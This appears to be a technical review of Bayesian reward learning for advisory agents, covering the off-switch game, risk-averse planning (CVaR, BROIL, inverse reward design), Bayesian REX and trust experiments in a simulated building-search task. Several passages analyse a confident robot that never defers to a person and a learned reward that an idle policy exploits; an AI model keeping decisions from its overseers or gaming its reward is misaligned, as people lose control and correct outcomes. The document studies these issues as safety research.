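For a single decision, the most valuable question is which action the person wants, and an agent can ask it by leaving the decision to them. For example, an agent that controls the armoured robot can send it, hold it back, or let the soldier choose.

Let *A* be how much better waiting is than entering for this soldier, and let *q* be the probability that the soldier would choose to wait. Letting the soldier choose gains *qA* on average compared with entering for certain.

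An agent that is certain of the weight thinks it knows *A*, so it expects to gain *qA* by letting the soldier decide. If *A* is positive, sending the robot gains *A*, which is at least as much as *qA*. If *A* is negative, holding the robot back gains 0, and *qA* can't be above 0. So the agent never expects to do better by letting the soldier decide than by deciding itself. It expects to do equally well if the soldier makes no errors, and worse otherwise.

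An uncertain agent has to average *qA* over the posterior. The soldier knows their own weight, so *q* tends to be high when *A* is positive and low when *A* is negative. This can make the average larger than the gain from any action the agent could choose on its own. If the soldier makes no errors, the extra gain equals the value of learning the weight.

With a uniform posterior and *p* = 0.7, the agent's best action without help is to hold the robot back. Letting the soldier decide instead changes the expected reward as follows:

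| Soldier's κ | Expected gain from deferring |
|---|---|
| No errors | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | −0.12 |

For a soldier with κ = 1, a plug-in calculation assumes a weight of 0.5 and an *A* of −1.5. It predicts that the soldier would wait by mistake 18% of the time, so deferring would lose 0.27. The plug-in agent would therefore make the decision itself, even though deferring gains 1.34 on average.

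Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a general version of this result. They build on the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or let a person approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot first learns the person's utilities from a set of their preferences, some of them mistaken. The proposition covers four cases:

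| | Person makes no errors | Person makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain | Deferring ties with the robot's best other option | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring may be best |

For the uncertain robot and the person who makes errors, we can simplify their formula by measuring everything relative to doing nothing. Let *d* be the posterior mean of the new action's advantage and *s* its standard deviation. The person compares the two options with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *e*. Deferring then has an expected gain of

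*d*Φ(*d*/τ) + (*s*²/τ)φ(*d*/τ), where τ² = *s*² + *e*²

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. The robot should defer if the result is larger than both *d* and 0. Without uncertainty, *s* is 0 and the second term disappears. The first term is then always below the larger of *d* and 0, unless *d* is 0, because Φ is between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0 and the robot is uncertain, deferring always gains something, since even an error-prone person knows more than a robot with no preference.

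The result depends on how certain the robot is, so a robot with a wrong point estimate will keep the decision as firmly as one with a correct estimate.

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with random utilities. Each person gave the robot 30 preferences, with errors. The robot used one of four summaries of the posterior: the mode alone, one of two bell-curve approximations, or samples from the full posterior. With the mode, the robot never deferred. The other three led to similar decisions, and the full posterior came closest to the best decisions.

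The result for the mode follows from the proposition, so the simulation is a check on the theory rather than separate evidence. The finding that rough approximations did nearly as well as the full posterior is more useful, because careful sampling often takes too much computation for an agent with many unknown weights. The comparison counted how often the robot chose each option, though, so it doesn't measure how much utility the worse decisions lost.

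### When deferring isn't worth it

The case for letting people decide is weaker if they often make errors. In the search task, a soldier with κ = 0.1 is erratic enough that the agent does better by choosing for them, even if it starts with a uniform posterior. The agent also needs an accurate estimate of κ, because if it underestimates κ, it will keep decisions that it should have left to the soldier.

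Some apparent errors may come from the way the agent asks. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who cares about two things and has no fixed way to weigh them against each other. When forced to choose, the person uses a weight drawn at random each time, so they may answer the same question differently on different days. A robot that assumes one fixed utility will treat this as error, especially when the two aims conflict. It then has less reason to defer, although the person has done nothing irrational. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and representing their two aims separately. But a robot that does this will sometimes be unable to rank its own options.

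Answering also takes time and attention. With a uniform posterior, *p* = 0.7 and κ = 1, deferring is not worthwhile, judged on that building alone, if it adds more than about 2.7 units of delay. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any penalty for communication, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a person who makes no errors. They conclude that people who want to keep control shouldn't penalise the robot for asking. But an agent with no penalty for asking may ask at every building, and Chajewska and colleagues warn that fatigue limits how many questions a person can answer.

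Uncertainty also gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer to a person. As the posterior narrows, an agent that maximises expected reward will leave fewer decisions to a person who makes errors. This is sensible if the estimate is right, but a wrong choice model can also produce a narrow posterior, as with the soldier who exaggerated the danger. If people should keep control even when the agent is confident, the agent needs a separate rule requiring it to defer.

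## Planning against a costly error about the weight

Advice that is best on average can still be very bad for a person with an unlikely health weight. Suppose a soldier's health weight has a 90% chance of being 0.4 and a 10% chance of being 0.95, and the drone reports *p* = 0.7.

| | Reward if *w* = 0.4 | Reward if *w* = 0.95 | Average | Average over the worst tenth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
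| Wait | −6.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 | −6.0 | 3.2 |
| Enter | −2.8 | −6.7 | −3.2 | −6.7 | 6.2 |

Entering is clearly better on average. But waiting is better if the agent looks only at the worst tenth of the posterior, or if it tries to keep the largest regret small. The agent can't tell this from the mean weight of 0.455, because a soldier known to have that weight should enter.

Each reward in the table already averages over whether there is a threat in the building, so the worst tenth reflects only uncertainty about the soldier's weight.

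### Worst case, worst tenth and regret

The worst-case rule picks the action whose lowest reward, over all the plausible weights, is highest. The result depends on which weights are plausible but not on how probable they are. This is a problem under the logistic rule, because no series of choices completely rules out any weight. With a uniform prior, the lowest reward for waiting is always −10, at a weight of 0, and the lowest reward for entering is always −10*p*, at a weight of 1. The worst-case rule then selects entering unless a threat is certain, whatever the soldier has done before. To be useful, it needs a cut-off for which weights count as plausible, such as the ends of a credible interval.

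Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst given fraction of the posterior, so it depends on the probabilities in the tail. Value at risk (VaR) is the reward at the edge of that fraction. In the example, entering has a reward of at least −2.8 under 90% of the posterior, so its VaR is −2.8 regardless of the possible −6.7. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR for this reason and because finding the plan with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general.

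People often define CVaR as the average of all rewards no higher than the VaR. This fails when the posterior is a short list of weights. Every reward for entering is at or below −2.8, so the definition would give the ordinary average of −3.2. Brown and colleagues use a formula that works for any distribution:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − *X*)] / *a* }

Here *X* is the reward, *a* is the fraction, and σ is a trial value for the edge of the tail. For entering, with *a* = 0.1 and σ = −2.8, the average in the brackets is 0.1 × 3.85. The result is therefore −2.8 − 3.85 = −6.65, as it should be.

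*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR is also the expected value under a worst-case change to the distribution. For the worst tenth, this change can multiply the probability of any weight by up to ten. An agent that plans for the worst tenth therefore has some protection if its posterior gives a dangerous weight too little probability.

Regret is how much worse an action does than the best action for the true weight. To calculate it, the agent has to find the best action under each candidate weight. Planning with the posterior mean minimises the average regret, so the advice can change only if the agent instead minimises the largest regret or the average of the highest regrets.

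Caution about the weight can lead an agent to accept a higher risk of injury. Take the Beta(8, 2) posterior from earlier, which has a mean of 0.80 and a long tail of lower weights. At *p* = 0.4, waiting has an average reward of −2.0 and entering −3.2. Waiting does worst when the weight is low, and its reward averages −4.5 over the lowest tenth of weights, which have a mean of 0.55. Entering does worst when the weight is high, and its reward averages −3.8 over the highest tenth, which have a mean of 0.96. An agent that compares these worst-tenth averages would send the soldier in without protection to guard against an unwanted delay, even though there is a 78% chance that waiting suits them better.

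A designer who wants fewer injuries should limit them directly. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that planning under such limits and planning for the worst reward function in a set are special cases of the same general problem.

### Inverse reward design

Suppose a designer gives the advising agent a health weight of 0.8 and tests it only at buildings with *p* = 0.7. Any weight above 0.59 would have produced the same advice there, so the designer's choice of 0.8 is weak evidence about what the agent should do at *p* = 0.3, where the threshold is 0.77.

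Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a method. They treat a reward function that a designer has written as evidence about what the designer wants. The method has four steps:

1. Find the behaviour that the written reward function produces in the environment it was meant for.
2. For each candidate true reward function, calculate how probable it is that the designer would have written this one. The probability rises exponentially with how well the behaviour scores under the candidate.
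3. Use Bayes' rule to get a posterior over the true reward function, and draw samples from it.
4. In a new environment, choose the route whose reward is highest under the sample that is worst for it.

Step 2 requires a sum over every function the designer could have written, which is usually too large to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways, by sampling some alternatives and by treating the written function as a set of demonstrations.

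"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot has to reach a target and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares, which the designer had not thought about. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each square. A robot using the method still entered lava less often than one that took the written reward function literally. Both robots did worse when the reward function depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

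The robot could choose the worst sample once per route or separately at every step. Choosing at every step is more pessimistic, since a different reward function can apply each time, but it worked better. Each sample then only has to capture the danger of one kind of terrain, rather than every kind along the route.

The worst-case rule, unlike a comparison of averages, depends on where each candidate's rewards have their zero. If we add 5 to both rewards for *w* = 0.95 in the opening table, the worst reward for entering rises to −2.8 while the worst for waiting stays at −6.0, so the rule's advice reverses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point. The average behaviour in the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. Regret doesn't have this problem because it compares rewards under the same weight,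 so any added constant cancels.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and combines them into one posterior. The robot then plans with the posterior mean, though the paper mentions risk-averse planning as another option.

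### Navigation from demonstrations

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to a simulated ground robot. A person drove the robot through part of a village, staying almost entirely on asphalt. That part had no mud, but the test routes did.

The program used a set of 64 candidate reward functions, each assigning one of four values to each of grass, mud and asphalt. It measured uncertainty about each terrain's value by entropy, scaled so that 1 means the choices have revealed nothing about it. If the entropy was at or above a threshold, the program used the lowest possible value for that terrain. Otherwise it used the posterior mean. This produced a single reward function that was fixed before the robot set off, which saved computation on the way.

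The table compares this program, with two different priors, to a standard method that keeps only one estimate. Each figure averages five runs.

| | Share of route 1 in mud | Share of route 2 in mud | Share of route 3 in mud | Length of route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% | 436 |
| Informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% | 431 |
| Single estimate | 31% | 17% | 90% | 267 |

The standard method left mud at its starting value of zero, higher than the value it had learned for grass. The Bayesian program avoided mud much better, although its second route was over 60% longer.

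These results are weaker evidence for the threshold rule than they look. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, both below the threshold of 0.99, so the robot used posterior means throughout. The improvement must have come from the prior and the averaging. With a threshold of 0.95 and the uniform prior, the rule would have applied to both grass and mud and given both the lowest value.

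### Balancing the average against the tail

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), lets a designer choose how cautious the agent should be. It finds the plan that maximises

λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

At λ = 1 this is ordinary planning with the posterior mean, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts. The method draws reward functions from the posterior and describes a plan by how often the plan takes each action in each state. It solves for these frequencies and σ together as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even with thousands of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and to environments whose workings the agent doesn't know in advance.

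The best plan may involve chance. For the soldier in the opening table, waiting at a random 41% of such buildings gives an expected reward of −4.1 under either weight, much better than the worst tenth of always waiting (−6.0) or always entering (−6.7). With BROIL, the agent would recommend this mix for any λ below 0.73 and always entering for any λ above it, so changing λ doesn't necessarily change the agent's caution smoothly. Mixing the two actions makes sense over a long mission, but at a single building it means choosing at random.

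Brown and colleagues' first test used a factory machine with four stages of wear. Replacing parts was expensive, while doing nothing was usually cheap but occasionally very costly. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and CVaR over the worst 1%, the plan for λ = 1 was never to replace parts. The plan for λ = 0 was to replace them sometimes in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved results in the worst 1% while lowering the average only slightly.

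The method can also measure reward relative to a baseline, such as what the demonstrator did. In a second test, a demonstration showed that white squares were better than red ones, but not how bad the red ones were. At λ = 0, the ordinary version took a shortcut over a red square, since white squares might be bad too. The baseline version avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had never entered a red square.

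Both versions did better than two earlier methods, one that ignored risk and one that planned only for the worst case. However, the comparison scored every plan under the same posterior that BROIL used for planning, so it shows that the optimisation works but doesn't test what happens if the posterior is wrong.

Measuring reward against a baseline partly answers the complaint that cautious agents are useless. If the soldier usually enters buildings like the one in the opening table, entering has a relative reward of zero under both weights. Waiting has a relative reward of −3.2 in its worst tenth, so an agent that must choose one action recommends entering. If the soldier usually waits, the agent recommends waiting. The agent departs from the person's habits only when the change looks good even in its worst tenth, so it also preserves any bad habits.

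### A high mean and a very low bound

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) uses the tail of the posterior to check an existing policy (a plan of action). *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) applied it to Atari games, where standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours of training for a single sample.

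The program learns from ranked recordings of play. A neural network first reduces each frame to 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Given two recordings, the program adds up each one's reward under a candidate reward function, then uses a logistic rule to calculate the probability of the observed ranking. This calculation requires no planning. With 12 recordings, which make 66 pairs, a laptop could draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

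To check a policy, the program estimates how much of each feature the policy produces, then multiplies this estimate by each sampled set of weights. This gives a distribution over the policy's expected score. The program reports its mean and its 5th percentile, which is a value at risk (VaR). The program also normalises the weights.

The clearest case comes from Beam Rider, a shooting game. Brown and colleagues suspected that the learned reward functions favoured long games, so they tried a policy that never did anything. The game then ran for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator stopped it.

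| Game and policy | Mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: best of four trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider: does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout: trained on the posterior mode | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout: never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The mean made the idle Beam Rider policy look nearly twice as good as the best trained one, and the 5th percentile revealed the error. But in Breakout, the same bound misleadingly ranked an excellent policy, which scored 401 points, far below one that never started the game. The best recording that the program had learned from scored only 32 points, so the excellent policy was doing things the recordings had never shown.

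A low bound therefore means that the posterior is uncertain about a policy, and the policy itself may be good or bad. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of each Breakout policy, the bound for the good one rose to 289.1 and the bound for the idle one fell to −13.5. The bound may be more useful for deciding what to ask a person about than for choosing a policy directly.

### Newer methods

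Some recent methods plan cautiously without a posterior. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start with a proxy reward, which only approximates what people want, and a reference policy already known to be acceptable. They assume the proxy and the true reward have correlation *r* in the situations the reference policy encounters. The agent then plans for the worst reward function that fits this assumption.

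They solved the worst case exactly. Let *G* be the new policy's average proxy reward, standardised so that the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *D* be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. The agent maximises

*rG* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *G*²)

If the assumption holds, the true reward exceeds that of the reference policy by at least this many standard deviations. A lower correlation *r* calls for more caution. The penalty term has about half the weight of the proxy reward at *r* = 0.9 and 2.3 times its weight at *r* = 0.4.

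Liu and colleagues tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering gridworld and a language model. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that only penalised departures from the reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. No principled way of choosing *r* exists yet, so they tried several values and settled on ones from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the task. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations the reference policy never visits, where the worst possible reward has no lower limit.

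*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's judgements. It recommends replacing an uncertain reward with

μ − σ² / (2β)

where μ and σ² are now the reward's posterior mean and variance. The coefficient β already sets how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to tune the caution separately.

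The formula assumes that the posterior is a bell curve, and it can mislead when the posterior is lopsided. In the opening example, the reward from waiting has a variance of 2.7 and the reward from entering only 1.3. A variance penalty therefore strengthens the case for entering, while CVaR favours waiting. Waiting has the larger variance because the soldier might hardly mind the delay, and the penalty counts this possible good outcome as a risk.

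### What caution costs and what it misses

Cautious planning can lose a lot and gain little. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares plans for the posterior mean with plans for the worst tenth in its 100 random gridworlds. A random plan scores 0 and the best plan under the true reward scores 100. The scores below come from ValueWalk's posterior, the more reliable one, except those for the true reward.

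| Posterior used for planning | Aim of the plan | Average score | Worst tenth | Score under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| ValueWalk | Worst tenth | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | Average | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL | Worst tenth | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |

With ValueWalk's samples, cautious planning lowered the average score by about 4 points and raised the score in the tail by 2. With QVIRL's faster approximation, it lowered the average by 17 and raised the tail score by less than 1. Both gains are smaller than the standard errors of the scores. The paper suggests that QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in the tail than at the mean, which would explain why planning for the tail helped so little.

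Even with an exact posterior, the advice can depend on small changes in the tail. If the probability of *w* = 0.95 in the opening example is 8% instead of 10%, entering averages −5.9 over its worst tenth of cases, and the agent recommends entering. Averaging over the worst eighth instead of the worst tenth has the same effect. A person's choices rarely determine a probability that precisely, so the advice may depend on the prior. A designer can repeat the calculation with several priors and fractions, and let the agent ask the person if the advice changes among them.

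The scale of the weights matters here, as it did for averages. If we fix the health weight at 1, the largest regret is 8.0 for waiting and 6.5 for entering, so entering is now the better choice under the regret rule.

Cautious planning does not help when the model has wrongly ruled out the true weight. The earlier soldier who exaggerated every danger had a true weight of 0.60, but the lowest tenth of the posterior averages 0.65. At *p* = 0.6, an agent that plans for that tenth therefore makes the same mistake as one that uses the mean.

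Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise warn that their method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. One variant of their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which avoids planning for absurd reward functions. This variant lost some of its advantage when the test rewards used features that it had not seen in training. Their general version, without that assumption, lost very little.

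## Tests of agents that learn the weight from a person

Bhat and colleagues have tested advising agents that learn a person's health weight, first with simulated soldiers and then with students.

### Simulated soldiers

In the simulation, every building has the same chance of holding a threat, which Bhat and colleagues call the prior threat level. The main comparisons use levels of 0.3 and 0.7. The drone is fairly accurate, with reports drawn from a distribution that peaks at 0.1 for an empty building and at 0.9 for one with a threat. Each simulated soldier has a health weight, a κ of 1 and a set of trust parameters from an earlier experiment with people. The agent has to estimate the weight and the trust parameters during the mission.

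Bhat and colleagues first gave the agent a fixed weight and tried many combinations of the agent's weight and the soldier's. Trust at the end of the mission could be very low when a cautious soldier had a reckless agent, or the reverse. The loss of trust was greater at a threat level of 0.7. When threats were rare, trust stayed high even if the weights differed, probably because agents with different weights all recommend entering when the drone reports little danger.

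They then compared an agent whose weight was fixed at 0.5 with one that started from a uniform prior and adopted the posterior mean as its own weight after each choice. For soldiers with weights below 0.5, trust did not clearly differ between the two agents. Soldiers with weights above 0.5 lost trust in the fixed agent but not in the learning one. For a soldier at 0.7, the gap in trust widened as threats became more common.

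This pattern follows from how the model defines success. Under the simulated costs, the agent fixed at 0.5 always recommends entering. For a soldier with a weight of 0.3, entering is better whether or not there is a threat, so the advice always succeeds. For a soldier with a weight of 0.7, the same advice fails whenever there is a threat. The table shows how the second soldier's trust changes, using the amounts from the earlier trust example (20 for a success and 50 for a failure).

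| Threat level | Share of advice that succeeds | Trust settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.48 |
| 0.575 (as in the experiments with people) | 43% | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.15 |

A simulated soldier loses trust in an agent with the wrong weight because the trust formula requires it, so the simulation shows what the trust model implies but not whether people behave that way.

Matching the soldier's weight didn't always help either. Extremely cautious soldiers had little trust in an equally cautious agent. Bhat and colleagues suggest that a compromise between the agent's own weight and the person's might work better, but they didn't test one.

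### Three agents and two experiments

In the experiments with people, each student played three missions of 40 buildings, one with each of three agents. The experimenters balanced the order of the agents and didn't tell the students which agent they were playing with.

- The non-learner kept a fixed weight and assumed that the person had the same one.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weight, and used it to predict their choices and judge whether its advice had succeeded. It still planned its recommendations with its own fixed weight.
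- The adaptive learner estimated the person's weight and adopted it.

The first experiment had 30 participants, and the learning agents started with an informed prior that favoured saving health. The second had 24 participants, and the learning agents started with a uniform prior.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
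| Agreements out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Willingness to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
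| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. The experimenters suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict. The result could also be chance, since they compared the agents on seven main measures, and seven independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 30% of the time.

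With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner did clearly better on trust, agreement and willingness to rely on it. Participants also reported less frustration and thought they had performed better with it. The non-adaptive learner did about as well as the non-learner, so the benefit seems to have come from changing the recommendations rather than from better predictions of the person's trust and behaviour.

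Measured performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, although team performance improved according to the University of Michigan account. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. If each person's scores in different missions had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the adaptive learner's advantage over the non-learner in the second experiment would be about −2 to 13 points.

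### How much of the gain came from a poor baseline

Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. The choice of prior for the learning algorithm can't directly explain this difference, because the non-learner didn't use that algorithm. The non-learner's fixed weight probably differed between the experiments.

An earlier pilot study supports this. In it, Bhat and colleagues say they also used the uniform prior to set the weights of the agents that didn't adapt, which implies a weight of 0.5. They suggested setting these weights from data in a future study, and the first experiment looks like that study. The two agents that didn't adapt probably started with a weight close to what participants wanted in the first experiment, but probably had a weight of 0.5 in the second, which is too reckless for most participants.

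If so, choosing a better fixed weight raised trust by 0.31, with a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.41. Learning from a uniform prior raised it by 0.23 over the poor baseline. Trust in the informed non-learner was also 0.08 higher than trust in the adaptive learner that began with a uniform prior, but the interval of −0.02 to 0.18 includes zero. Comparisons between the experiments are weaker than those within each one, because the experimenters didn't randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. Still, both groups were students at the same university, and little else seems likely to explain such a large difference in the non-learner's results.

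The adaptive learner's main achievement was therefore recovering from a bad starting weight. This is useful when nobody has data on similar people, but it is not evidence that adjusting the weight to each person works better than using a good average weight.

The task may also have made individual differences hard to detect. With the simulated costs, the threshold for waiting is 0.53 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.91 at *p* = 0.1. If the drone reports only these two values of *p*, the agent gives the same advice for any weight between 0.53 and 0.91. Actual reports vary around 0.9 and 0.1, and the experiments may have used different costs. But if the conditions were similar, the agent needed to learn little more than that the person was moderately cautious, which an informed prior would already include.

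Bhat and colleagues note that people in this scenario tend to favour health, and suggest studying a task with more balanced aims. Learning the weight should be more useful where people differ enough to need different advice. If half the soldiers had a weight of 0.4 and the other half 0.8, no fixed weight would suit both groups at a building with *p* = 0.9.

### Where the informed prior came from

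The data for the informed prior appear to come from *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), which reports an earlier experiment with 45 adults by the same group. Each unprotected encounter with a threat removed 5 health points, as in the later experiments, but deploying the armoured robot took about 10 seconds instead of 15.

This affects the weight if the agent counts each deployment as the same number of units in both versions. Suppose a person waited above *p* = 0.25 when the delay was 10 seconds, which corresponds to a weight of 0.80 with the simulated costs. With a 15-second delay, the same person would wait only above 0.375, and the weight would be 0.73. A prior from the earlier experiment would make people look slightly more cautious than they are.

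The earlier participants also received a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their time and the soldier's final health. A person who wanted the money would have followed the trade-off in the bonus formula, whatever they thought of the soldier's safety. The researchers later changed the interface to give people more information for their own decisions. Despite these differences, the prior seems to have been good enough for this task.

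### How many independent results there are

The adaptive learner with a uniform prior succeeded in two separate tests, the pilot and the second experiment. The study in the book chapter reports the same 24 people as the second experiment, with identical averages and standard deviations.

The pilot had 12 engineering students and also found that they trusted the adaptive learner most. Bhat and colleagues said in the pilot paper that they were still collecting data, so the 24 students in the later study may include some or all of those 12. The evidence that people trust an adaptive learner more than an agent fixed at 0.5 may come from only 24 students, all at one university.

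The difference in trust is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not apply to other groups. These participants were playing a game and could see the drone's report for themselves. A soldier in real danger could react very differently to an agent that recommends going in without protection.

### Agreement is not the same as good advice

An agent can get people to agree with it by recommending what they would have done anyway. Bhat and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way. They think participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves and chose similarly with all three agents. Only the adaptive learner could match these choices, which led to more agreement and perhaps more trust and less workload. If so, its advice may have made the mission more pleasant without improving any decisions.

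This explanation is hard to reconcile with the disuse model. If participants ignored the advice and chose for themselves, their acceptances were as informative as choices made without advice, but the learning agents treated those acceptances as partly due to trust. The adaptive learner may therefore have learned more slowly than it could have.

Whether the decisions improved also depends on how one scores them. The experimenters used the weight each participant stated on the slider. A mission that ends with 80% of the soldier's health and 40% of the time remaining scores 72 if the participant set the slider to 0.8 for health, but 60 if they set it to 0.5. Participants set the slider again before each mission, so the same person could get different scores for the same result.

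This scoring can also penalize the adaptive learner for advice that fits a person's choices exactly, if the person's stated weights differ from the weights inferred from their choices. Scoring with the inferred weights would instead favor the learner, because it would assume that the learner had inferred them correctly. Reporting health and time results separately would avoid both problems, since readers could then apply any weights they liked.

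Even a perfectly inferred weight may be a poor guide for the team. Bhat and colleagues note that a person's values may not be the best ones for the task. In a real search, for example, a soldier who never waits may put others at risk, and an adviser that adopts this soldier's weight will encourage the soldier not to wait.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared an agent that uses the posterior mean with one that uses the full posterior. The non-learner had no posterior, and both learning agents used only the mean of theirs. The results therefore can't show how much the errors from using only the mean to predict choices and judge advice affect people.

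Such a comparison would probably have found little difference in this task. Suppose a soldier has a weight of 0.7, and the drone reports 0.9 at the 23 buildings with threats and 0.1 at the other 17. Suppose also that the agent gives the right advice for this weight and trust stays at 0.65, the adaptive learner's average. With the simulated costs, the posterior's standard deviation would be roughly 0.16 after 10 buildings and 0.08 after 40. For most of the mission, an agent that used the full posterior would give the same recommendations as one that used the mean, and make similar predictions.

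A better test would use threat levels near people's thresholds and look at the first few buildings separately. It would also score the agents on how well they predict the next choice and the next trust report, because the width of the posterior should matter most for those predictions.

### A weight that changes during the mission

All the agents so far assume a constant weight, although a person who is running out of time may start taking more risks.

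Suppose a soldier has a health weight of 0.9 for the first 20 buildings and 0.5 for the last 20, and the drone reports *p* = 0.5 at every building. With κ = 1 and no advice, the soldier waits 97% of the time at first and 8% of the time later. Over the whole mission, the soldier waits about 21 times, nearly always in the first half.

An observer who starts with a uniform prior and assumes a constant weight gets a posterior mean of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Both of the soldier's real weights are at least eight standard deviations from that mean. The model also predicts a 52% chance of waiting at each building, which is badly wrong in both halves of the mission.

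The observer makes this mistake because the static model ignores the order of the choices. It treats 20 waits followed by 20 entries the same as those choices in a random order. The total number of waits fits a weight of 0.67 very well, so the observer has to compare early and late choices to notice the mistake.

The advice would also be slow to change. After 40 buildings, the estimate is still just above 0.667, the threshold at *p* = 0.5. An agent that learned from these choices would therefore still recommend waiting at the end of the mission, 20 buildings after the soldier stopped wanting to wait.

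An agent that gives advice during the mission could adapt much faster, because it learns so little from acceptances. Suppose the agent considers the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely, and trust stays at 0.8. If the soldier accepts advice to wait at 20 buildings with *p* = 0.5, its mean estimate of the weight rises to 0.84. One refusal then lowers the estimate to 0.63, which is enough to change the recommendation.

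### Letting the estimate drift

The simplest way to follow a changing weight is to use only recent choices. After the change in the example, the last ten unadvised choices would give an estimate centred near 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. This is four times as wide as the static posterior, but it is centred near the true weight.

Another way is to include the possibility of change in the model. Before each update, the observer assumes a 5% chance that the person's weight has been replaced by a new one from the prior:

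new prior = 0.95 × old posterior + 0.05 × original prior

Bayes' rule then works as before, with the same five candidate weights. The next table compares the means for a soldier who waits without advice at 20 buildings with *p* = 0.5 and then starts entering.

| Choices so far | Constant weight | 5% chance of change at each building |
|---|---|---|
| 20 waits | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 waits, 1 entry | 0.90 | 0.60 |
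| 20 waits, 2 entries | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The second model reacts at once, but it also overreacts to mistakes. A soldier whose weight is still 0.9 will enter by mistake about 3% of the time, and one such entry lowers the estimate to 0.60. If the soldier waits at the next building, the estimate recovers to 0.85. A lower assumed chance of change would make the estimate steadier but slower to follow a real change. The observer could learn what chance to assume from other people's missions.

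The full posterior matters more here than with a constant weight. Each update adds some uncertainty, so the posterior never narrows completely. After the first entry, it puts 41% probability on a weight of 0.9 and splits the rest fairly evenly among the other four weights. The mean of 0.60 doesn't show that the observer is undecided between a slip and a real change of priorities.

### Weights that depend on the situation

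If a person's priorities change for a reason that the agent can observe, the agent can predict the change instead of reacting to it. For example, the trade-off rate might depend on *s*, the share of mission time remaining:

*w* / (1 − *w*) = 9ˢ

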